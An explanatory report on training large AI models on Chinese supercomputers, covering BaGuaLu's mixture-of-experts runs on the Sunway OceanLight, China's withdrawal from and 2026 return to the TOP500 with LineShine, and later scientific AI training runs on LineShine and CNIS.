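# Chinese supercomputers used to train large AI models: BaGuaLu on Sunway and what came after

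## The new-generation Sunway supercomputer and its absence from the TOP500

BaGuaLu is a software system for training very large AI models on a Chinese supercomputer, the New Generation Sunway. Its developers presented it in April 2022 at Principles and Practice of Parallel Programming, a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. Their paper describes runs on 96,000 of the machine's processors. The largest model in the paper had 174 trillion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion, about a thousandth as many.

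The general press picked up the story in June with the South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* (2022). The article likened the parameter count to the number of synapses in a human brain and put the machine on a par with Frontier, the US system that had just taken first place in the world ranking. A member of the research team confirmed to the newspaper that the presentation was authentic, but asked for anonymity because the matter was sensitive. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* repeated the story and called the machine OceanLight, the name still used in the West. The Decoder's *Artificial intelligence China researches brain scale AI* was more careful and described BaGuaLu as a tool that might soon train such models.

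A parameter count alone is weak evidence of ability, since a large model can have learned very little. The more solid news was a conference paper's description of the machine, which covered its processor, memory and network in some detail. China had never entered the machine in the TOP500, the ranking most people use to compare supercomputers.

### What the TOP500 measures

Supercomputer speed is measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is 10^18. FLOP, without the final S, refers to a count of operations rather than operations per second.

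A FLOPS figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number format used. FP64 stores each number in 64 bits and carries about 16 significant decimal digits, while FP32 carries about 7 and FP16 about 3. Most scientific computing needs FP64 because rounding errors accumulate over long chains of dependent steps, as in a climate simulation. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of noise, so their training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer and keeps longer formats for sums where errors would build up, an approach called mixed precision. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip of the same size can process more of them per second.

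The TOP500 has appeared every June and November since 1993, and entry is voluntary. To get a machine listed, its operator has to run a test called Linpack and submit the result, as Jack Dongarra explained to the South China Morning Post. Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, introduced the test and co-founded the list. In Linpack, the machine solves *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns in FP64. This takes about (2/3)*n*³ FLOP, and the score is that number divided by the running time. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives *n* as 37,647,359 for LineShine, the Chinese machine now in first place. The run therefore took about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or four and a half hours at LineShine's score of 2.198 EFLOPS.

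A newer test, HPL-MxP, sets the same kind of problem but lets the machine do most of the arithmetic in short formats and then refine the answer to FP64 accuracy. The scores of June 2026, from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), show how far the two tests can part ways:

| System | Linpack, FP64 (EFLOPS) | HPL-MxP (EFLOPS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
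| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank, Japan) | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

CHIE-4 uses Nvidia B200 chips, which Nvidia designed for AI. It has a sixteenth of LineShine's FP64 speed and ranks 21st on the main list, yet it reaches about 40 percent of LineShine's speed in mixed precision. Even HPL-MxP is only a rough guide to AI performance, because it measures how fast a machine solves equations, not how fast it trains a network. The list also has large gaps because most cloud companies do not submit their AI clusters, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). The policy researcher Jimmy Goodrich told Reuters that if they did, the current leader "would not crack the top five".

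### The hardware of OceanLight

Each node of OceanLight (one computer within the machine) has one SW26010-Pro processor and 96 GB of memory. The processor has 390 cores, divided into 6 core groups that each have 64 cores for computing and one to manage them. BaGuaLu ran on 96,000 nodes, which together have 37.4 million cores and about 9.2 petabytes of memory.

The BaGuaLu paper puts the peak speed of a node at 14.03 teraFLOPS (10^12 FLOPS) in either FP64 or FP32, and at 55.30 in FP16. For the whole run that gives:

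- FP64 or FP32: 96,000 × 14.03 teraFLOPS ≈ 1.35 EFLOPS
- FP16: 96,000 × 55.30 teraFLOPS ≈ 5.31 EFLOPS

These figures are theoretical peaks, which a program would reach only if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. OceanLight's peak is four times higher in FP16 than in FP64, the same ratio as on LineShine's processors, and by that measure it is a scientific computer that can also run AI workloads.

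*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), a later paper from other work on the machine, supports these numbers. It lists 13.824 teraFLOPS per node in FP64 and 55.296 in FP16. The FP16 figures agree after rounding, but the FP64 figures differ by 0.2 teraFLOPS. Six more cores would contribute about that much, so BaGuaLu's figure probably includes the managing cores and the later paper's excludes them.

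The network joins nodes in groups of 256, called supernodes. Every node can communicate at full speed within its supernode, but the 256 nodes share the equivalent of 48 links to other supernodes, so the bandwidth between supernodes is 3/16 of the bandwidth inside one. The flame paper gives the same ratio.

How much this matters depends on what the nodes have to send one another, and large-scale training has two main communication patterns. In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes its own share of the training examples and computes its own gradient, a list of small corrections to the parameters. The copies stay identical only if they all apply the same average gradient, (1/*N*)(*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ), where *N* is the number of copies. An All-Reduce is the operation that adds up the values from every copy and returns the sum to all of them.

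A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model also needs a different kind of exchange. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to only one or a few of them. The model's total parameters are all the numbers it stores, while its active parameters are those that any one token passes through, and these determine most of the arithmetic per token. With 64 equal experts and two per token, a token uses 1/32 of the parameters in an expert layer, so the total can grow into the trillions without a proportional increase in computation. But the experts are on different nodes, so tokens must be sent to their experts and the results sent back. Every node sends different data to every other, in an exchange called All-to-All. Spread evenly over 96,000 nodes, this exchange would be poorly suited to OceanLight, because a node shares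 its supernode with only 255 of the other 95,999, and more than 99.7 percent of the data would have to cross the narrow links between supernodes.

### How outsiders knew about unlisted machines

Researchers who run one program across an entire supercomputer generally have to describe the machine so that others can judge their results. BaGuaLu is one example. Another is the simulation of a quantum circuit on the new Sunway that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, the field's main award for very large computations. *The Next Platform*, a trade publication, had heard about the quantum results before their release and, in its article *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, treated them as a clue to the design and scale of the unannounced machine.

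Some of the information travelled by word of mouth. According to Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, China did not boast about its first exascale machines (those above one EFLOPS) but let enough leak to US experts for the news to get around. Morgan, who co-edits *The Next Platform*, offers the following figures as estimates, with a good many words like "maybe" and "rumored":

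| System | Date | Peak, FP64 (EFLOPS) | Linpack (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight, 41.93 million cores | March 2021 | not given | 1.22 |
| Tianhe-3, early version | late 2021 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Tianhe-3, complete | December 2023 | 2.05 | 1.57 |

Tianhe-3 is a separate Chinese design that pairs Arm processors with accelerator chips. Morgan's text gives OceanLight's performance as 1.22 "petaflops", plainly a misprint for exaflops, since a petaflops is a thousand times smaller and the passage is about reaching exascale.

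Morgan's core count for OceanLight is 12 percent higher than the number BaGuaLu used. At 390 cores per processor, it implies about 107,500 nodes, whereas the flame paper gives 102,400. With the larger node count, the FP64 peak would be about 1.51 EFLOPS. A Linpack score of 1.22 EFLOPS would be 81 percent of that peak, which is believable because LineShine reached 80 percent of its peak and Sunway TaihuLight, OceanLight's predecessor, reached 74 percent. At TaihuLight's rate, the full OceanLight would still score about 1.1 EFLOPS.

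OceanLight probably passed one EFLOPS on Linpack, and if the March 2021 date is right, it did so more than a year before Frontier went into production in May 2022. This is still an inference, because Dongarra said in 2022 that the list's organisers had received no benchmark runs from either OceanLight or Tianhe-3. He has nonetheless drawn conclusions from the papers. He thought that three Chinese exascale machines might already be running, according to Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*. He later told the *Wall Street Journal* that "The Chinese have machines that are faster," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*.

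### Why China stopped submitting

Accounts of when China withdrew from the TOP500 differ by as much as seven years. Balci (2026), in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, dates the last new Chinese entry to 2016, the year TaihuLight took first place. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017, and Reuters gives 2023. Most of the disagreement disappears if one separates the flagship machines, which stopped appearing first, from the ordinary ones, which continued to appear for some years. China still had more systems on the list than any other country in 2022, according to Chik's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, although OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were both missing from it.

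The closest thing to an explanation from the Chinese side comes from one scientist involved in the project, who spoke to the *South China Morning Post* anonymously and without permission and blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. The newspaper's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* gives the same explanation and reports that submissions had "halted indefinitely".

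Everything more specific is conjecture, some of it well informed. According to insideHPC, the "consensus theory" is that China feared further trade sanctions if it revealed what it had. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* reports that Dongarra similarly called geopolitical tension the likely cause. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a June 2026 conference talk in which James Lin, vice director of the computing centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, showed a slide matching Chinese entries in the TOP500 with Chinese names on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign bodies that American firms may not supply without a licence. Lockwood, an American supercomputing specialist, concluded that the United States had in effect turned the ranking into a hit list.

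The match is suggestive, but it does not establish causation. Export officials would have reason to target the centres with the largest machines whether or not those centres had entered a ranking, and they could read the research papers too. A Chinese computing society publishes its own list of the country's top 100 supercomputers, and insideHPC found that the exascale machines were absent from that list as well, which fits a fear of exposure better than a quarrel with the TOP500.

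### The return in 2026

On June 23, 2026, LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen, displaced El Capitan at the top of the TOP500. It runs on Chinese-designed processors without GPUs. No Chinese system had led the list since 2017, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

When Dongarra visited LineShine, his hosts told him that they had built it without government funding and therefore felt free to submit results. Lockwood, who quotes the *New York Times* on this, was not fully convinced. Nobody at the June conference would name who had paid for the machine, and Lockwood had heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission. If both stories are true, state-funded machines may still face some kind of restriction on submitting, which would explain why OceanLight and Tianhe-3 remained off the list even after LineShine appeared. Goodrich saw the entry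 as a political message meant to persuade the world that export controls do not work.

Other large Chinese systems have not followed LineShine onto the list. LineShine kept its place in November 2026, but the TOP500 (2026) organisers wrote that "No other big system from China was reported". A smaller new system did appear, a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators, which ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) picked out as one of the more interesting entries. The performance needed to make the list keeps rising, and older Chinese machines have presumably been dropping off. Balci counted 40 Chinese systems on the list of November 2025, and the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives 30 for the following June. By November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine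 retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), China had the fastest machine but only 18 systems in all, which placed it seventh among countries and regions. The United States had 163.

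## How BaGuaLu trained mixture-of-experts models on 96,000 processors

At the start of a BaGuaLu training step, each node takes its own batch of tokens and first runs them through the ordinary layers, which every node has a copy of. Each expert layer needs two All-to-Alls, one to send the tokens to their experts and one to bring the results back. After the last layer, the software computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions were. It then works backwards through the layers to compute each parameter's gradient, which measures how much that parameter contributed to the error. This takes two more All-to-Alls per expert layer. Finally, nodes that hold copies of the same parameters add up their gradients with an All-Reduce, and the optimizer uses the average to correct the parameters.

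All of this is standard for MoE training. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He, Qiu et al., 2022) addresses how to do it over OceanLight's low-bandwidth links between supernodes.

### Which traffic gets the fast network

MoDa, BaGuaLu's scheme for assigning work to nodes, combines data parallelism with expert parallelism, in which different nodes hold different experts. It runs All-Reduce inside supernodes and All-to-All across them, even though this means almost all of the All-to-All data has to leave its supernode.

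The reason lies in the paper's formula for the communication time of a step:

*T* = *V*ᵣ/*B*ᵣ + *V*ₐ/*B*ₐ

Here *V* is the volume of data and *B* the available bandwidth, with *r* for All-Reduce and *a* for All-to-All. Set the bandwidth inside a supernode to 1, so that the bandwidth between supernodes is 3/16, and suppose that the All-Reduce moves 16 times as much data as the All-to-All. Then:

- All-Reduce inside, All-to-All across: 16/1 + 1/(3/16) ≈ 21
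- All-Reduce across, All-to-All inside: 16/(3/16) + 1/1 ≈ 86

Under the formula, whichever operation moves more data should get the fast network, regardless of how complicated its communication pattern is. The two layouts tie only when the volumes are equal. An All-Reduce carries one number for every parameter the nodes share, while an All-to-All carries a list of numbers for every token. With billions of parameters per node and a modest batch of tokens, the All-Reduce moves much more data.

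In a test, MoDa's layout ran at 386 petaFLOPS and the reverse layout at 235. The 64 percent gain is far less than the fourfold difference in the worked example because communication is only part of a training step. If the test had the same 16-to-1 traffic ratio and no communication overlapped with arithmetic, communication took about a fifth of each step under MoDa and about half under the reverse layout.

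In one passage about checkpoints, the copies of a model saved to disk so that training can resume after a crash, the paper describes the layout the other way round. This is probably a slip, since both the formula and the measurement favour All-Reduce inside supernodes.

### Keeping every expert busy

A router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. Every node has to wait for the slowest one before the model can move to the next layer, so one overloaded expert can delay the entire machine. Ma and colleagues found that earlier balancing methods left some experts only 30 percent used. Their routing method, SWIPE, gives each expert an equal number of inputs by sending some tokens to experts that were not the router's first choice. It is hard to know whether this harms the finished model, because any harm might appear only in a much longer training run than the paper describes.

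Routers have improved since then. In *BaGuaLu-2*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a successor to BaGuaLu for GPU clusters, also from Tsinghua University. They found that the heaviest load was less than 1.2 times the average in 97.1 percent of training steps, but rose as high as 2.6 times the average in the rest. Such spikes are dangerous mostly because a GPU that suddenly receives too many tokens runs out of memory, which crashes the whole job.

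Zhai and colleagues argue that the usual remedies cannot prevent these spikes because they adjust the router at least one batch too late, using loads it has already produced. A fixed quota like SWIPE's would prevent the spikes, but only by overriding the router.

### Memory and number formats

Most of the memory taken up by each copy of a model goes to the optimizer. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter, and mixed-precision training usually adds an FP32 copy of the parameter itself. That makes 12 bytes of optimizer data for a parameter that takes up 2 bytes in FP16. Without ParO, BaGuaLu's method for reducing this memory use, 256 nodes with copies of the same parameters would each store the same 12 bytes per parameter. ParO splits the optimizer data across the nodes, so that each node updates only its share of the parameters and then sends the new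 values to the others. Split across 256 nodes, the optimizer data takes up about 0.05 bytes per parameter on each node.

FP16 has a narrow range, from about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 65,504 in magnitude. Smaller gradients round to zero, and their parameters stop changing. BaGuaLu therefore sets the format layer by layer and keeps FP32 where FP16 would harm training. This made training 92 percent faster than in FP32, with a similar loss curve over 500 steps.

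The speed-up is well below what the hardware allows, since a node's FP16 peak is almost four times its FP32 peak. Much of each step must have gone to work that FP16 speeds up less, such as the remaining FP32 layers and the network traffic. 500 steps are enough to catch a crude error in accuracy, but large training runs can become unstable much later.

The team also reworked how the cores within each node use memory, which raised measured bandwidth from 0.24 to 240 GB/s. The hardware maximum is 307.2 GB/s, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*.

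### How fast the three models ran

The paper reports the following speeds in mixed precision. The shares refer to the FP16 peak of 96,000 nodes, 5.31 EFLOPS.

| Total parameters | Sustained speed (EFLOPS) | Per node (teraFLOPS) | Share of FP16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 1.180 | 12.3 | 22% |
| 14.5 trillion | 1.002 | 10.4 | 19% |
| 174 trillion | 0.230 | 2.4 | 4% |

The 14.5-trillion-parameter model is the largest that ran at over one EFLOPS, though not in the FP64 arithmetic used for the TOP500 ranking. Zhai and colleagues reached 35 percent of the GPUs' peak performance with BaGuaLu-2.

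The drop at 174 trillion has a lot to do with the way the team reached that number. The model has 3 expert layers with 96,000 experts each, and every expert has 604 million parameters:

3 × 96,000 × 604 million ≈ 174 trillion

That is one expert per layer for each node, so no expert has a copy. MoDa's layout depends on copies. When the nodes of a supernode hold the same experts, a node needs only one partner in each of the other 374 supernodes, but in the largest model each node has 95,999 partners. A node with a batch of 96,000 tokens would have, on average, one token for each expert in a layer, and a network handles many small messages much less efficiently than a few large ones.

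ParO doesn't help much here either, because it saves work only where several nodes would otherwise update the same parameters. Each node has to update its own 1.8 billion expert parameters at every step, compared with an average of about 150 million in the 14.5-trillion-parameter model with the work evenly split. These are the most likely causes of the low speed, though how much each contributes is uncertain.

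Memory was less of an obstacle than The Next Platform estimated. The machine's 96,000 nodes had 9.2 petabytes of memory, or about 53 bytes for each of 174 trillion parameters. Storing a parameter, its gradient and Adam's two averages in FP32 takes 16 bytes. The Next Platform could not see how the machine would reach 174 trillion parameters without 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. It assumed that the nodes could hold at most 14.5 trillion parameters in FP32, but at 4 bytes each, those would take up 58 terabytes, less than 1 percent of the memory.

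### What 174 trillion parameters amount to

If each token uses one expert per layer, it passes through 3 × 604 million, or 1.8 billion, expert parameters. The ordinary layers bring the number of parameters used per token to about 2 billion. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, so it does nearly 90 times as much arithmetic per token as the BaGuaLu model.

Later MoE models are sparse too, but not remotely to this degree. The figures for the other models below come from a survey by Zhai and colleagues:

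| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total divided by active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 3.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32 |
| BaGuaLu's largest | 174 trillion | about 2 billion | about 87,000 |

A team with enough memory can increase a model's total parameter count almost without limit by adding experts, but training those experts is difficult. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens. If SWIPE divided that many tokens equally among 96,000 experts, each expert would see about 3 million, or one token for every 200 of its parameters. Training this model properly would take far more text than GPT-3 used, and most of the experts' capacity might still be wasted.

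### How far the training went

The paper's only loss curve at the full batch size is for the smallest of the three models. The team trained this 1.93-trillion-parameter model for 500 steps on half the machine, "due to budgetary concerns", and the loss ended at 3.46. If this is the usual measure of language-model loss (cross-entropy per token, in natural logarithms), the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among *e*^3.46 ≈ 32 equally likely tokens. The curve is evidence that the software worked and that the model was learning, but 500 steps is a small fraction of the tens or hundreds of thousands that complete training runs for large language models commonly take.

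The paper reports a speed of 0.230 EFLOPS for the 174-trillion-parameter model but no loss curve. The team must have run at least some training steps to measure that speed, so it is fair to say that the machine could run such a model. The paper offers no evidence on whether the model would have learned anything useful. It also gives no scores on downstream tests, which cover tasks such as answering questions or describing images.

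Outsiders have no obvious way to find out for themselves, because Ma and Zhai's project page, *BaGuaLu*, lists neither code nor weights (the trained values of a model's parameters).

In their abstract, Ma and colleagues write that BaGuaLu "can train" models with 14.5 trillion parameters and "has the capability to train" ones with 174 trillion. By June 2022 the main news story had dropped this distinction. The *South China Morning Post* reported that the team had used the machine to train a model with 174 trillion parameters, and it mistook BaGuaLu for the name of the model. *China achieves ‘brain-scale’ AI with latest supercomputer* (Cuthbertson, 2022), in the *Independent*, was more accurate in saying that the machine "ran 174 trillion parameters". The Decoder was the most accurate, reporting that the team had trained the 1.93-trillion-parameter model and had only demonstrated that the larger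 ones were possible.

### The comparison with the brain

The researchers used "brain-scale" to describe models with more than 100 trillion parameters. The comparison is reasonable as a count, since a common estimate for the human brain is 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Some estimates are up to ten times higher. A model with 174 trillion parameters exceeds the lower figure but falls well short of the higher one.

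The South China Morning Post went further and called the model "as sophisticated as a human brain", but its parameter count does not support that claim. A synapse is more complex than a single stored number, since it passes signals on with a delay and changes with use. The BaGuaLu model also has only three expert layers, and the paper gives no sign that its parameters were trained more than a little.

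Sparsity alone is a weaker objection. The BaGuaLu model uses about one in 87,000 of its parameters for any given token, but the brain also has only a small fraction of its synapses active at any moment.

Four years later, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) attempted brain scale more literally, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires a spike when it reaches a threshold. The researchers used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each of about 20,000 small regions and how densely to connect the regions. They ran the network in a normal condition and in one meant to resemble epilepsy. In the second, a sample of 5,638 neurons fired less regularly.

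CerebroSim is neuroscience software and does not train an AI model. Its synapses have strengths and delays drawn at random from normal distributions, and these stay fixed during a run, so the network cannot learn. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity, the process by which real synapses strengthen or weaken with experience, because they considered the biological evidence too thin to set it up reliably for a whole brain.

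Without plasticity, the program also doesn't need to store the synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, the program regenerates its connections by feeding the same seed into a random-number generator. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. The parameters of a newly initialised BaGuaLu model could in principle be regenerated the same way, since a neural network's parameters normally start as random numbers too, but they have to be stored once training has changed them.

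Most of an AI model's arithmetic is multiplying large matrices, which suits the hardware, whereas a brain simulation spends much of its time looking up scattered connections and does little arithmetic on each. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaFLOPS, about 1.1 percent of the FP64 peak of the nodes it ran on.

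## Other AI training on Chinese supercomputers

Two papers from the spring of 2026 describe training AI models other than language models across entire Chinese exascale machines. One team trained on arrangements of atoms and the other on satellite images. Both teams wrote their papers as prize entries. Dongarra counts 14 submissions related to the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize that used LineShine. A team can measure the speed for such an entry in minutes or hours, so a high speed does not mean that the run produced a finished model.

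### A model of atoms on two machines

In *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented MatRIS-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that predicts the forces between atoms. Its largest version has 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.89 billion are active. They ran it on LineShine and on the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which has 5,632 nodes with eight GPU-like accelerators each. Each accelerator peaks at 470 teraFLOPS in FP16 but only 65.5 in FP32.

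The peaks below are for the nodes that the AI runs used, in EFLOPS:

| Machine | FP64 | FP32 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIS, 5,632 nodes | 1.47 | 2.95 | 21.2 |
| LineShine, 20,480 nodes | 2.47 | 4.94 | 9.9 |
| OceanLight, 96,000 nodes | 1.35 | 1.35 | 5.3 |

CNIS is the most AI-oriented of the three, with an FP16 peak 14 times its FP64 peak, compared with about four times on the other two. MatRIS-MoE could make little use of the extra FP16 performance because it trains in FP32.

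To simulate a material, chemists calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms a tiny distance and repeat. Density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, gives accurate forces but is slow. MatRIS-MoE learns from its results and, according to Zhou and colleagues, is about a hundred times faster. Small errors in the predicted forces can build up over many steps until the simulated material behaves in ways no real one would, so the team kept to FP32, although language models train well in FP16 or even FP8.

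Training also needs second derivatives. The model's main output is a single number, the energy *E* of an arrangement of atoms. The force on atom *i* is the slope of that energy with respect to the atom's position, *F*ᵢ = −∂*E*/∂*X*ᵢ. A network could predict forces directly, but they might not correspond to any energy, and a long simulation could then gain or lose energy from nowhere. Deriving the forces from the energy avoids this, but it means that the training error already contains a derivative. The optimizer then needs the derivative of that error with respect to the parameters *θ*. For a squared error on one atom:

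∂/∂*θ* |*F*ᵢ − *F*ᵢʳᵉᶠ|² = −2 (*F*ᵢ − *F*ᵢʳᵉᶠ) · ∂²*E*/∂*θ*∂*X*ᵢ

Here *F*ᵢʳᵉᶠ is the correct force from density functional theory. A language model needs one forward and one backward pass per training step. MatRIS-MoE needs a forward pass for the energy, a backward pass for the forces, another backward pass through the force calculation, and a final backward pass for the error in the energy. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the extra passes double the computation and memory.

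### Splitting the atoms and the experts

MatRIS-MoE represents a material as a graph with an edge between every pair of nearby atoms. Most of the computation happens on the edges, which correspond to tokens in a language model. The training data contain 473 million arrangements of atoms and about 3.6 trillion edges.

Janus, the team's training software, groups workers into units of eight, where a worker is one accelerator on CNIS or one group of 38 cores on LineShine. Each worker stores an eighth of the parameters and their optimizer data, and collects the rest from the others just before it is needed. The workers also divide up the experts and the atoms of a large graph. Eight such units share a small batch, and many copies of this arrangement process different batches and combine their gradients with an All-Reduce. Software for language models is designed for a single backward pass, whereas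 Janus has to reassemble the parameters for each of the four passes and wait until the last one to combine the gradients.

MatRIS-MoE's experts are easier to keep evenly loaded than BaGuaLu's were. A language model's router decides where to send each token using values the model has just computed, so the load isn't known in advance. MatRIS-MoE chooses experts by chemical element, so Janus can count the load for every layer at the start of a step. It then assigns the experts in order from busiest to least busy, giving each one to the least busy worker. Routing by element also keeps the predicted energy smooth, because an atom that switched experts during a simulation could cause a sudden jump.

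For the All-to-All exchanges, Janus groups the data by element, rescales each group and sends it in FP16 instead of FP32, which halves the traffic. This and other improvements made a training step for the largest version 2.9 times faster on CNIS and 5 times faster on LineShine, in tests on an eighth of each machine.

### Speed and the finished model

On the full machines, Zhou and colleagues measured these speeds:

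| Machine | Total parameters | Speed (EFLOPS) | Share of FP32 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIS | 2.47 billion | 0.75 | 25.4% |
| CNIS | 11.5 billion | 1.05 | 35.5% |
| LineShine | 2.47 billion | 0.86 | 17.5% |
| LineShine | 11.5 billion | 1.20 | 24.4% |

BaGuaLu's fastest run was about as fast, at 1.18 EFLOPS, but it used mixed precision. LineShine was faster than CNIS here because it has a higher FP32 peak. CNIS would probably be faster in FP16.

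The figures exclude start-up, which took about 18 minutes on CNIS and 24 on LineShine. With start-up included, the largest version averaged 0.76 EFLOPS on CNIS and 1.03 on LineShine over 1,000 steps. The start-up time would hardly matter in a run of several days.

Batch size matters more. The team increased the batch as they used more of the machine, so that every worker had the same amount to do. When they kept the batch fixed and scaled from an eighth of the machine to all of it, the largest version reached only 0.60 EFLOPS on CNIS and 0.67 on LineShine. Large batches keep the hardware busy, but the model may learn less from each example. In a test on 1 percent of the data, raising the batch from 512 to 4,096 arrangements increased the final energy error by at most just under 10 percent, but the largest batches on LineShine had about 15,000 arrangements.

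Zhou and colleagues write that their software cuts training from weeks to hours. For the largest version this is an extrapolation, and their figures for it are inconsistent. A step on the whole of CNIS took about 2.8 seconds. In one passage, 1,000 steps cover 30 million arrangements, so a pass through all the data would take about half a day. Elsewhere they give the largest batch on CNIS as about 4,000, which would make a pass take nearly four days.

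The team fully trained only a smaller version with 1.09 billion parameters, 190 million of them active, and cited limits on time and computing power. It is a real, working model. In the team's comparison with three other models, its average errors included:

- **Strained molecules (Wiggle150):** 0.85 kcal/mol, against 0.93 for UMA, the next best model
- **Relative energies of different forms of ice:** 2.47 kJ/mol, against 6.70 for UMA
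- **Reaction energies on catalysts (OC20NEB):** 0.08 eV, where UMA did better with 0.04

UMA has 1.4 billion parameters, and its developers trained it in 21 days on 256 Nvidia H200 GPUs. The finished MatRIS-MoE is a good result for chemistry, but a model of its size does not require an exascale machine. The evidence that CNIS and LineShine can train larger models comes only from speed tests.

### Is CNIS on the TOP500 under another name?

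CNIS is almost certainly not on the November 2026 TOP500 list, at least at its full size. If it reached 65 percent of its FP64 peak on Linpack, as Frontier does, it would score about 0.96 EFLOPS and easily make the top ten. ServerNews reports that the top ten did not change between June and November 2026, and that the fastest newcomer was a South Korean system with 342.6 petaFLOPS. The new China Telecom entry does not match CNIS either, since its host processors have 56 cores and those in CNIS have 64.

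Zhou and colleagues do not name the maker of CNIS or its location. In the same year, the manufacturer Sugon announced a cluster with 60,000 processors in Zhengzhou for scientific AI, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). In July, Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes as the first domestically produced AI cluster with 100,000 accelerator cards. CNIS has 45,056 accelerators, and there is no good evidence that it is part of either cluster.

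### LineShine's processor and memory

LineShine's LX2 processor has 304 Arm cores on two pieces of silicon, and the cores have their own circuits for multiplying matrices. Morgan credits the design to the Shenzhen supercomputing centre and Huawei, but Tom's Hardware reports that the centre has not named a vendor. Rißka reports in *LineShine im Detail* (2026) that the machine has been in service since early 2026.

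Each LineShine processor has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, and 256 GB of slower DDR memory. Each CNIS accelerator has 64 GB of HBM, but its HBM is slower, at 1.8 TB/s compared with LineShine's 4 TB/s.

This makes training a large language model awkward but possible. Mixed-precision training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter, including the gradient. At that rate, 2 billion parameters would fill one processor's HBM, leaving no space for the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. But Dongarra puts the whole machine's HBM at about 1.5 petabytes, and a trillion parameters with their gradients and optimizer values would fill only about 1 percent of that.

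The HBM is split into 4 GB pieces, each next to its own group of 38 cores. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, measured 450 GB/s when cores read from their own piece, 170 GB/s from the other half of the processor and 45 GB/s from the other processor in the node. Cores read from their own DDR at 125 GB/s. Reading the other processor's HBM is therefore slower than reading local DDR, so programmers have to plan carefully where to put data.

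Running a trained model is easier than training it because it needs no gradients or optimizer data. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB in FP16. It could fit in one processor's DDR, which has a bit over a quarter of the HBM's local speed, or in the HBM of five processors. The choice affects how fast the model can answer, because the hardware must read all the active parameters to produce each token, unless it serves many users at once and can share each read among them.

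### The satellite-image model

Zhang and colleagues' training run is probably the best guide to how LineShine would perform when training a language model. They trained a 6.3-billion-parameter dense transformer, the same broad type of network as GPT-3. The run used BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range than FP16 but fewer significant digits.

The model is designed to compress satellite images by a factor of up to 10,000. Satellites photograph the Earth repeatedly, so a model trained on the archive can already approximate what a place looks like. The satellite sends a very small summary of a new image. On the ground, the model starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a full image, guided by the summary, the location and the date.

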